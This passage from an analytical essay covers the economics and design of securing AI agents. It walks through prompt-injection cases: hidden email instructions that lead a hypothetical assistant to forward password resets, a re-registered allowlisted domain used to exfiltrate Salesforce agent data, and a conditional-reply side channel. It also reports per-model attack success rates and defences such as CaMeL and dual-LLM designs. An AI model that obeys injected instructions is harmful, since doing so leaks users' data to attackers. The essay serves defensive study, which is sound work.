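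The vendors of the broad and narrow support agents are in a similar position, because they gave the buyer identical answers. If the broad agent is cheaper or does more, it wins the sale. The gaps in the AI Agent Index show that buyers often can't turn to published evidence instead.

The comparison with used cars is imperfect, because a car seller knows whether the car is bad, while an agent vendor that has never tested its product may know no more than the buyer. Large customers can also insist on running their own tests, which lets a secure vendor prove its claim. But Anderson notes that the person choosing a product often isn't the person who suffers if it fails. Managers buy from big names even when they know the product is poor, because they are unlikely to be fired for it. Such a customer might not ask for a test even if one were available.

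### Losses that fall on others

In the invented example, $6 million of the $10 million loss falls outside the company. Anderson's best evidence that who bears the loss affects behaviour comes from disputes over cash machines. In the US, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson writes that banks in those three countries grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed. US banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

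Four countries are a small sample, and their banks differed in other ways. Still, the lower spending suggests that a bank facing the losses may look harder for measures that work, as well as having more reason to pay for them.

The same problem arises when an attacker uses one party's system to harm another. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might pay $100 for software that protects them, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. An agent with an open mail tool creates this kind of risk, because an attacker who takes control of it can send convincing messages from the company's address to people who have never dealt with the company. Those people bear most of the resulting loss.

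With agents, several companies can also be involved in a loss. The firm that wrote the agent may be best placed to narrow its access, but the firm that deployed it handles the complaints, and the people whose records leaked had no say in either firm's decisions. The company in the example bears $4 million of the cost because of lost customers, legal claims and fines. Unless these make it bear the whole cost, it will undervalue the protection.

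### When delay makes sense

Delaying security can be reasonable for a new company, which needs a first customer more than a secure product. According to Venture in Security, its founders typically have a 90 to 99 per cent chance of failing within a few months, so it would be "ridiculous" for them to worry about a breach before they know what to build.

Suppose the company in the invented example could do the same work a year after launch for the same $300,000, and would never do it if the product failed first. Waiting saves the $300,000 if the product fails, but adds $240,000 to the company's expected losses in the first year whether the product fails or not. Waiting is therefore the better choice for the company if the chance of failure is above 80 per cent, as it would be for many start-ups. If we count everyone's losses, not just the company's, the extra risk in the first year costs $600,000,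 so waiting would be the worse choice even if failure were certain.

That calculation assumes a full year of exposure to a $10 million incident. A prototype that lasts three months and holds no real customer data puts far less at risk, and its founders are right to leave most of the security work until later. The case for waiting is weaker once the agent holds other people's records, even if the company is young. A start-up that can't pay for the damage it causes also leaves its customers with more of the loss than an established company would.

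Waiting can save effort too, because the tools improve. A developer who built their own authorisation scheme for MCP when it was released might have thrown it away once the standard one arrived.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit

The most precise argument for limited spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, which asks how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. Let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The expected loss is v × L. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), with each further dollar achieving less than the one before. The company wants to make this as large as possible:

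[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The first part is the expected saving and the second is the cost. The company should keep spending until one more dollar saves only one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad classes of the function S, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37 per cent of the original expected loss. It is usually well below that.

A simple case shows where the number comes from. Let E be the expected loss before any spending, and suppose each dollar removes the same small proportion, k, of whatever expected loss remains. The best amount to spend is then ln(kE)/k, provided kE is greater than 1. As a share of E, that is ln(kE)/(kE), which reaches its maximum of 1/e, or 36.8 per cent, when kE equals e (about 2.718). The best amount is smaller if protection is less effective than this, because less of it is worth buying, and also if it is more effective,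 because a smaller sum is enough.

In the invented example, the company's expected loss without the work is 10 per cent of $4 million, or $400,000 a year. The limit is about 37 per cent of that expected loss, or $147,000. This is less than half of what the work costs, which seems to support the manager who delays. Over three years, however, the expected loss is $1.2 million and the limit is about $441,000, which is more than the work costs. If everyone's losses are counted, the limit is about $368,000 in the first year alone. Applying the percentage to the $4 million cost of an incident instead of the expected loss would give almost $1.5 million, ten times the correct limit for one year.

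The limit also caps the best amount to spend only when a company can choose any amount, and many design decisions are all or nothing. If a single fix cost $390,000 and removed the whole $400,000 expected loss, it would be worth buying at 97.5 per cent of that loss. Issuing narrow credentials is closer to this kind of purchase than to adding protection a dollar at a time, because half of a credential service may protect nothing. The company should therefore compare the project's cost with the saving. In the example, that comparison still favours delay for a manager who counts only the company's losses over one year, but not for anyone who counts losses over a longer period.

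### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their model is simplified. It counts only the company's own losses, so a company can follow the formula perfectly and still leave its customers badly protected. The model also assumes that the company is indifferent to risk, and it excludes catastrophic losses, for which that assumption is unrealistic. A $4 million loss that a bank could easily absorb might put a small software firm out of business, so the small firm has good reason to spend more than the formula suggests to avoid it.

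A more important omission for agents is that security spending in the model lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but not the loss if it does. Least privilege often reduces the loss instead. The narrow support agent may be as easy to fool as the broad one, but an attacker gains far less from it. Gordon and Loeb use the model to suggest that extremely vulnerable information may be too expensive to protect, and that a company may do better to concentrate on information of middling vulnerability. A company whose agent reads messages from strangers can also keep most of the information out of the agent's reach.

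The model also has only one period, so it can't show what happens if the same work costs more after launch. And it holds the threat constant, as the invented example did by assuming a 10 per cent chance of an incident every year. Events in late 2026 made a constant threat look doubtful.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that Britain could face an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. He said attackers could now find and exploit weaknesses on a huge scale, including ones that organisations had tolerated for too long. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation at the time. Three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked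 rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The attackers were using software written for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) cites Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike, who described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker asked a model to find a way in, without telling it how, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw.

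None of the weaknesses was new. But the NCSC warned that a forgotten key or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Abandoned agent pilots that still have their credentials could be a source of such keys.

The reports of the NCSC's warning give no figure for the rise in breaches. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, which estimated the rise at 30 to 100 per cent. Some of the companies said they had turned away organisations asking for help. The sample is small, the companies sell protection, and their estimates differ, so the claim that breaches have doubled is best read as the top of a range.

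Even the bottom of that range would change the manager's decision in the invented example. If both chances of an incident rose by 30 per cent, to 13 per cent without the work and 5.2 per cent with it, the company's expected saving in the first year would rise from $240,000 to $312,000, just above the cost. If both chances doubled, the saving would be $480,000. A company that sensibly decided to wait when it settled its plans in the summer could therefore have found by December that the work was worth its cost.

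Applying such an increase to a support agent is a guess. The NCSC was describing attackers who use agents against all kinds of systems, not attacks on companies' own agents. It also said that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks are noisy enough for defenders to detect. A company with unpatched servers might therefore reduce its risk more by spending the $300,000 on patching them than on its agent's credentials. That is a reason to choose carefully among security projects, but it does little to justify spending the money on another feature.

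## What makes security hard to add to an agent later

The calculation in favour of waiting used the same $300,000 cost for security work done a year after launch. The cost stays the same only if nobody comes to rely on the access the agent started with.

### An email assistant from prototype to retrofit

In a hypothetical example, two engineers spend two weeks building an assistant that reads and answers business email. They use the mail provider's permission for the whole mailbox instead of working out which narrower permissions they need. They put their own instructions, the user's request and the emails into one context. They let the assistant email any address and open any web link because they don't yet know which ones it will need.

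This carries little risk while the engineers are testing on their own mailboxes. But the demonstration goes well, and within a year 400 firms are using the product. An accounts department has the assistant search five years of mail for unpaid invoices every quarter. A logistics firm lets it act on messages from drivers, such as "please move the delivery to Thursday and tell the warehouse". A sales team uses it to answer enquiries from strangers and look up their companies' websites.

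Then a prospective buyer's tester sends the assistant an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards a batch of password-reset messages to the tester. The company now needs to retrofit security, which means adding it after the agent's access, data flows and users are in place.

The engineers start by replacing the full-mailbox credential with narrower ones. Nobody recorded which permissions each customer needs, so the engineers log the assistant's requests for a month and remove the permissions it didn't use. The invoice search didn't run that month, so it fails at the end of the quarter. Each customer's administrator also has to approve the new permissions. Some take weeks, and the company has to keep the old credentials working until they finish.

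Separating trusted text from untrusted text is harder, because the logistics firm's favourite feature depends on the assistant following instructions from outsiders. A driver's request to move a delivery is one such instruction, and so is an attacker's request to forward passwords. The company could rebuild the feature so that a driver's message can change a delivery date and nothing else, but it would have to do something similar for every customer that uses the assistant this way. The assistant also keeps notes on past conversations without recording who wrote what. The engineers can't recover that information, so they must either delete the notes or treat them all as untrusted.

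Limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations stops the sales team from answering new enquiries. Customers ask for exceptions, and somebody has to maintain the list. An August 2026 article from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes what can happen when nobody does. Researchers at the security firm Noma paid about five dollars to re-register an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's approved list. They hid instructions in a web form that fed Salesforce's agent platform, and the agent sent customer data to the domain.

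The company could also check each action against fixed rules before it happens, an approach O'Reilly calls "simple to state and hard to retrofit". If the agent's request has separate fields for the vendor and the amount, ordinary code can compare the amount with a limit. If the agent writes "please approve the Acme invoice" as free text, another model has to interpret it, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too. A team whose prototype passes requests as prose has to restructure them before ordinary code can check them.

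Huang (2026) similarly warns in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* that if a team doesn't decide what its agent may do on its own, it can't later tie the agent's access to the user's purpose without rewriting the software that coordinates the agent. Huang gives no measurements, and the email assistant example shows only why a retrofit takes a lot of work, not how much.

### Instructions and filters

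The company could more easily tell the assistant to ignore commands in emails and add a filter for suspicious text. An engineer could do both in a day, no administrator would have to approve anything, and customers could work as before. This is probably why companies that add security late usually choose such measures. O'Reilly says, without citing a survey, that most enterprise teams secure their agents by cleaning inputs, strengthening instructions and running classifiers over incoming content.

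*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) concludes that these measures make attacks harder but aren't guaranteed to stop them. It discusses a furniture shop's chatbot with a classifier that rejects off-topic questions. The classifier judges each message as a whole, so a customer may get an off-topic question through by including a question about sofas in the same message.

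A filter can guarantee something simple, such as the removal of non-printing characters that an attacker might use to hide stolen data. It can't guarantee that the remaining text contains no malicious instruction, because there are endless ways to word one. Researchers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, for example in *The attacker moves second*, a study cited in *PACE* (2026). For the email assistant, a filter strict enough to block every instruction from outsiders would also block the drivers' emails.

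### How often attacks on current models succeed

Replacing the model may help the assistant more than any filter, and it's nearly as easy as adding one. Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports published with its models, give injection results for different settings. The table combines figures for three 2026 models, reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
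|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt by an adaptive attacker | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 environments kept out of training | About 31% before safeguards |
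| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

An agent's security depends as much on its setting as on its model. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but did badly when it operated a graphical interface. An email assistant is probably closer to the graphical interface tests than to the coding ones, because strangers write much of what it reads.

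Persistence helps attackers. On the graphical interface, their chance of success rose from 17.8 per cent with one attempt to 78.6 per cent with 200. If the attempts had been independent, 24 would have given a 99 per cent chance, so some targets seem to hold up however often somebody tries.

The fall from 31 per cent to zero in the browser is striking. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because VentureBeat's figure for Opus 4.8 excludes safeguards and the figure for Opus 5 may include them. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would also be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. If Gray Swan's 2.0 per cent carried over to real mailboxes, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 assistants would take over about 20 of them.

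Progress has been uneven. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between two older models on safety tests for coding and computer use, but set a new best on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic has since released newer models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the rates in the table may be out of date for customers on the newest model.

### Designs that limit what an injection can do

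A company can instead assume that some attack will fool the model, and limit the damage it can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a strict version of this principle, in which untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six design patterns that follow it, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

In their example, a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. If a stranger's calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the schedule somewhere else, an ordinary agent could follow it. In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data. Here the agent plans to read today's calendar and then email John. The malicious invitation can't add another action or, in this plan, change the address, but it can still alter what the email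 says. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends checking the plan against fixed security rules before running it, then keeping it unchanged.

A plan made of steps that are harmless on their own can still do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still get it to find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

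The *dual LLM* pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user wants to write to an address mentioned in a long email. The quarantined model finds the address and stores it under a label. The privileged model calls the mail tool with that label, and ordinary software replaces the label with the address. An injection could make the quarantined model store the wrong address, but the privileged model never reads the attacker's words.

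The accounts department's invoice search could use a simpler version called *map-reduce*. A separate model reads each email and can only answer yes or no to whether it contains an unpaid invoice. A malicious email could wrongly end up on the list, but it couldn't affect how the system treats any other email.

The *action-selector* pattern is stricter. The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results, so injected text in those results can't influence it. However, the agent loses much of what makes a language model useful. *Context minimisation* protects against hostile users. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

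### CaMeL and data tracking

The remaining pattern, *code-then-execute*, has the agent write a short program for each task. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues present such a system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For John's schedule, the program would read the calendar, ask a model without tools to format the entries, and email the result. The program contains the planned actions, and untrusted text can only supply values for it to use.

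CaMeL also tracks those values with tags that follow them through the program. Before each tool call, a monitor checks the tags on the data involved. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, shows why two models alone aren't enough. In one example, an injection makes the quarantined model copy the user's private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. The attacker hasn't added any action, because the plan already included sending a reply. With tags, the monitor can detect the private data in the reply and block it.

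The same analysis describes a leak that tags on data can miss. Suppose the assistant's plan is to reply "I'll call today" if a message is urgent and "I'll call this week" if it isn't, and the quarantined model can see both the message and the user's notes. An attacker sends a message saying it is urgent only if the notes mention a merger. Neither reply contains anything from the notes, so neither carries a suspicious tag, but the attacker can tell from the reply whether the notes mention a merger. To prevent this, the system must also track what influenced the program's choices.

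Research on the approach has continued. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) argues that what an agent can do should depend on the user's task and on where the text in its context came from. *RATION* (2026) explores access control based on numerical risk estimates.

A new email assistant may lose few features under these designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the choice and order of such an assistant's actions should depend on untrusted data, so most requests would work as well as they would without these designs. The plan has to be flexible enough for a request like "tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week", where the agent doesn't know at the start how many emails it will send. But the logistics firm in the example wants outsiders' messages to determine what the assistant does. If the company had made the assistant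 plan first from the beginning, that customer would have asked for a delivery-change feature instead of building its routine around an assistant that follows instructions in outsiders' messages.

### What companies deploy instead

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 59 academic papers with 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. It sorts defences that involve the user's intentions into five categories.

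| Defence | Papers | Production systems, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration: limits on folders, networks or services | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval: a person accepts or rejects an action | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification: written rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling: tags on data, as in CaMeL | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring: checks of each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

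One comparison of research and industry describes a sharp mismatch between them, but its counts show a milder one. More papers studied written policies than any other category, and two-thirds of the production systems have them. The mismatch is clearest for trust labelling, which eight papers studied and no product offered. The comparison relied on public documents, so it could also have missed protections that companies use but don't describe publicly.

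Approval prompts may be common because they need little redesign. A developer can put one in front of an existing tool without changing the credential, the context or the outbound traffic. Trust labelling, which no product had, requires changes to how data moves through the whole agent. But ease of adding a defence can explain only part of the pattern. Intent anchoring should also be fairly easy to add, since a second model can compare each proposed action with the user's request, and no product had that either. Scope limits can take significant engineering, yet they were slightly more common than prompts.

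Wang and colleagues instead think the pattern exists because companies have learned that people judge their own intentions more reliably than a model does, and that users find trust labels hard to understand. They didn't ask companies why they made these choices, so their data don't show which explanation is right.

### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts work only while somebody reads them. Wang and colleagues note that asking a coding agent to "refactor the authentication module" can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command or external call. People start to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue.

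Suppose an employee reviews 40 of the email assistant's actions a day, 250 days a year, and one in 5,000 is malicious. Of the 10,000 actions she reviews each year, two will be malicious on average. Approving everything is almost always right and saves her time, so she learns to stop checking. She may also miss an attack even when she does check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a careful reviewer could miss data hidden in non-printing characters, and that an email is harder to review by voice than on a screen.

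Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce the interruptions, but each click widens what the agent can do without asking. Wang and colleagues found only two systems that let users or administrators narrow those permissions again. Huang describes the same drift in organisations, where a team launches with tight limits, finds the approvals annoying, and loosens the limits until the agent does far more than anyone originally authorised.

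Asking only about risky actions might work better. Wang and colleagues cite an academic system, RTBAS, that prevented every targeted attack in controlled experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2 per cent. No production system they studied used this approach. They also cite a model that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1 per cent accuracy. It could help draft rules for a person to check, but it shouldn't make the decisions itself because it gets roughly one in seven wrong.

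### Whether late fixes cost many times more

Software engineers often say that a mistake costs ten or a hundred times more to fix late in a project than early. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of this idea to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related works. Boehm used data from IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s. His cost curve rises about a hundredfold for large projects and much less for small ones, but the underlying data points aren't available to check.

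Later evidence was often weaker than it looked. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine "studies" of the effect. According to Menzies and colleagues, only Boehm's used real project data. Four of the others used fictitious examples, and the one with the neatest progression (1, 10, 100, 1,000) gave no source.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the idea on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged how long they spent on each task and when each defect arose and was fixed. A typical mistake in the requirements took 13 minutes to resolve in an early review and 24 minutes in system testing. For coding mistakes, the time rose from 10 minutes to 13. Most differences were statistically indistinguishable from noise. The only clear increase was for planning mistakes that surfaced when developers tested individual units of code. These took three times as long to resolve.

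All the projects used the same development method. It aims to catch problems early, and two of the researchers work for an organization that promotes it. Most of the projects were also small, with a median team of six people. More importantly for agents, the records stop before delivery, when no customer has built anything on the product. The researchers reply that the older studies reported enormous increases even before delivery, whereas their own study found none. That is a good argument against a universal multiplier, but it doesn't cover what happens after launch.

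Menzies and colleagues define a defect as anything that needs changing to make the product correct. The email assistant's problem also doesn't fit that definition, because the full-mailbox credential did exactly what the engineers intended. Menzies and colleagues accept that a bad early decision about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to change later.

It seems best, then, to drop the multiplier and ask what depends on the part that needs fixing. If the assistant fails to check the size of an attachment, fixing that may take about as much work next year as it does now. Narrowing the assistant's credential takes more work with every customer who relies on the broad access. A company with three customers and good records of what they use might finish the change in a week.

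The size of the increase is disputed, but it also has a limited effect on the decision. In the earlier example, waiting a year was better for the company if the product had more than an 80 per cent chance of failing within that year. If the work becomes three times as expensive after launch, that threshold rises to 93 per cent. It rises to 98 per cent at ten times and 99.8 per cent at a hundred times. An established company that expects its product to survive should do the work before launch in all of these cases. If better tools instead halved the cost of doing the work later, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent.

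### Waiting for better models

The strongest reason to wait is that models are improving without any effort from the company. The email company could get an improvement like the one from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 by changing models over a weekend, while retrofitting security might take months and annoy its customers. If models keep improving this way, some of the security work the company does now may turn out to be unnecessary.

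But a lower success rate reduces risk only if the harm from each successful attack stays about the same. On Gray Swan's test, an attacker's chance of success fell from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent, a factor of 2.75. If the company meanwhile connects the assistant to its customers' payment systems, and a hijacked assistant can then do 2.75 times as much damage, the expected loss is the same as before. Agents' access seems to be growing, since most managers in the survey Zorz reported had recently dropped human approval for some actions.

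Better resistance may even encourage this. O'Reilly warns that each uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer, although the weakness is still there. If an attack does get through a newer model, or the model makes a serious mistake on its own, the full-mailbox credential exposes as much as it did before. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, like David C, has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

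The two engineers could have prepared for security controls without building them all at the start. They could have recorded who wrote each piece of text, given the assistant's requests separate fields, and sent all its outbound traffic through one point, even if that point allowed everything at first. These steps would have added perhaps a few days to the prototype. They wouldn't have stopped the tester's attack, but the company could have tightened its controls later without first having to find out what its customers had built.

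## How passing an audit comes to replace being secure

The prospective buyer in the email assistant example sent a tester, who found the problem with one message. Many buyers can't do that. They may have nobody who knows how to attack an agent, or the vendor may not allow it. Instead, they ask for a certificate from somebody who can judge the agent's security. Sellers, auditors and buyers then all have more reason to care about getting the certificate than about whether the agent is secure.

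### From the buyer's request to the closed sale

Suppose a large buyer asks the email company for a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's report on how a company protects its customers' data. The company doesn't have one, so the sale stops. This seems to be a familiar worry for AI start-ups. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Scytale, a compliance company, drove an LED truck around New York Tech Week in June. The truck's message was that your prospect has just asked for SOC 2 and you don't have it. Scytale profits from this worry, but it presumably expected founders to recognise the situation.

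The email company decides what the audit will cover. It can define the system as its cloud servers and customer database, and mention the assistant only as an application that runs on them. This is accurate and makes the audit cheaper, but it leaves out what the assistant is allowed to do inside customers' mailboxes. The company also proposes the controls that the auditor will test. If it lists "managers review staff access every quarter", the auditor checks that the reviews took place. But the auditor may never look at where the assistant sends mail unless the company lists a control such as "the assistant can email only approved addresses". The auditor still has to judge whether the listed controls meet the standard's criteria, but those criteria are general enough to leave the company a lot of choice.

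To prepare for an audit, staff gather policies, screenshots and meeting minutes. Saving a record of an access review takes a few minutes, while working out which mailbox permissions an AI assistant needs could take weeks. Either could satisfy an auditor who is checking that a review took place, so a busy team will usually do the quicker one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the audit has made one part of security measurable, so staff shift their effort to that part.

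When the audit report arrives, the buyer files it and signs the contract. The manager who approved the security budget considers the job done. An engineer who asks for money the next month to replace the full-mailbox credential has to explain why it needs replacing when the auditor found nothing wrong. Nobody has lied, but the buyer wanted to know whether the assistant could leak its mail, and the audit didn't cover that.

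The seller also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who asks awkward questions may lose the client to a faster and cheaper firm. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that accountants who perform SOC examinations fear that software vendors' promises of quicker, cheaper reports will damage the credibility of the service.

### What SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 cover

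The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. A report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to TechInformed. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, often three to twelve months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during that period and check whether the company closed their accounts.

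A Type II report contains some evidence that controls worked. It lists the auditor's tests and any failures, which is why the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that a SOC 2 report isn't a certification. A buyer who only asks whether the vendor "has SOC 2" misses most of that information.

Even a careful audit could pass the broad support agent, whose credential can read every customer record. Suppose the vendor's control is that a manager approves each account's access and reviews it every quarter. The auditor finds the approval and all four reviews. The control worked as described, but one malicious ticket can still make the agent send the whole database to a stranger. The vendor of the narrow agent would get the same result from the same test.

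ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It covers how an organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, checks them and corrects mistakes. The organisation sets the scope and explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses. An outside body audits the organisation for a certificate that normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between. But managers may accept a risk instead of reducing it, so the email company could record prompt injection as a risk, have an authorised person accept it and still pass, provided the auditor found the process sound.

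ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies a similar approach to AI. It requires an AI policy, clear responsibilities, and assessments of how a system could affect people, which makes it more likely that somebody asks what harm an agent could do. But certification covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether a particular agent is safe. An auditor doesn't have to try a prompt injection to confirm that a company has a procedure for testing for them and follows it.

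The speed at which agents change is also a problem for all three. A report on last year's controls may describe an agent that has since gained new tools and a different model.

### Evidence from hospitals

Researchers can use US hospitals to study whether this kind of compliance lowers risk, because hospitals must disclose breaches and detailed records exist of the security technology they use. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues distinguish symbolic from substantive adoption. They compare symbolic adoption to putting an alarm sticker in the window of a house that has no alarm. Substantive adopters build security into their daily work.

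The study covered between 3,998 and 5,882 hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013, roughly 80 per cent of all US hospitals. It measured investment by counting how many of ten security technologies each hospital used, including firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. It found 938 breaches, counting every hospital in a group when the group suffered one. This method gave 515 affected hospitals for 2005 to 2010, compared with 234 in an earlier study by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson.

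Angst and colleagues couldn't see which hospitals were symbolic adopters, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over time. They then checked which characteristics predicted membership in each group. Hospitals in the worse group were more likely to be older, smaller, for-profit or faith-based, to belong to small hospital systems, and to be slow to adopt new technology. The researchers had predicted that symbolic adopters would have these characteristics. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but these tended to fall in the better group.

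Across all hospitals, those with more security technology had more breaches. In 2005, each additional technology was associated with about 40 per cent higher odds of a breach. The researchers shifted the timing of the data to check whether breaches were causing the purchases, and the results barely changed. They suggest that hospitals known for advanced security may attract attackers. The association grew stronger each year in the symbolic group but did not change significantly in the substantive group. By 2013, the symbolic group's estimated chance of a breach that year was 38 percentage points higher.

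That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The model grouped hospitals by their breach histories, so one group was bound to come out worse. Only 2.1 per cent of hospitals had a breach in 2013, so the worse group was probably no more than about a twentieth of the total. More technology wasn't associated with fewer breaches in either group. The safer conclusion is that counting security products is a poor way to measure how secure an organisation is, which is a problem for questionnaires that count them.

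In a 2014 study, Kwon and Johnson examined whether it matters when and why an organisation invests in security. Using data on 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, they compared investments made before a breach with those made in response to one. They estimated how different factors changed the rate at which organisations that hadn't yet had a security failure went on to have one. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* reports that early investment was associated with fewer failures, smaller breaches and lower notification costs than reactive investment.

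Early investment had less effect when it came from outside pressure. According to the summary, this is because an organisation facing a mandate may try to satisfy it instead of analysing its own threats. Outside pressure didn't seem to hurt what organisations learned from their own breaches. The finding is a reason to design mandates carefully, but not to abolish them. Organisations that invest voluntarily may be better run in the first place, and the comparison leaves out any benefit from mandates that make organisations invest when they would otherwise have invested nothing.

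A later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018), is more directly relevant to certificates. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that formally attested to "meaningful use" of electronic health records, a programme that also covered protecting patients' data, with others that had a similar estimated likelihood of attesting. They then compared how breaches changed in each group. For example, if breaches fell by three per hundred hospitals among those that attested and by one per hundred among the others, the estimated effect of attestation would be a fall of two per hundred.

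Hospitals that attested had fewer external breaches in the short term, but saw no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by insiders rose at first, possibly because staff were still learning new record systems, and fell in the longer term. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. These results suggest that attestation is more than paperwork, but they don't support treating it as lasting protection against attackers, who can adapt after a hospital has passed.

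None of these numbers should be applied to AI agents, because the hospitals were mostly installing standard products under health privacy law, and an agent can do serious damage without causing a reportable data breach. The way organisations respond to outside demands probably does carry over. An agent vendor can buy a monitoring tool to satisfy a buyer and never read its alerts, much as a hospital could. The problem may be worse for agents, because a firewall's function is fairly settled, while an agent's risk depends on tools and permissions that can change every week.

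### The Delve dispute

Delve sold software that promised to make compliance much faster, and had reached a $300 million valuation. In March 2026, a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver accused it of producing fake reports, which would remove the security work from compliance altogether. Delve denies the accusation.

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed leaked draft reports, 494 of them for SOC 2. The same passage about security software appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 drafts. The 259 Type II drafts had identical test results. In all of them, the auditor supposedly couldn't test how the client handled security incidents because none had occurred, or whether it deleted departing customers' data because no customer had left. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied invented board minutes and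 that auditors signed reports without checking them.

DeepDelver, writing as a Delve customer, says Delve first asked for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if both audits had cost nothing, the price would have covered only $30 an hour for the testers. DeepDelver says the test never took place and that their company used the report anyway. Many large customers never read it, but others asked for the evidence behind it, and the company lost several deals because it had none.

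Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March, says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It describes the pre-filled documents as templates for customers to edit, and shared wording as normal in compliance work. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, was more apologetic in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was dropping some audit firms, halting automation that involved audits, and offering free re-audits and penetration tests. He also accused an attacker of buying Delve's product under false pretences and stealing data for a smear campaign. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's other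 founder described this as "parting ways".

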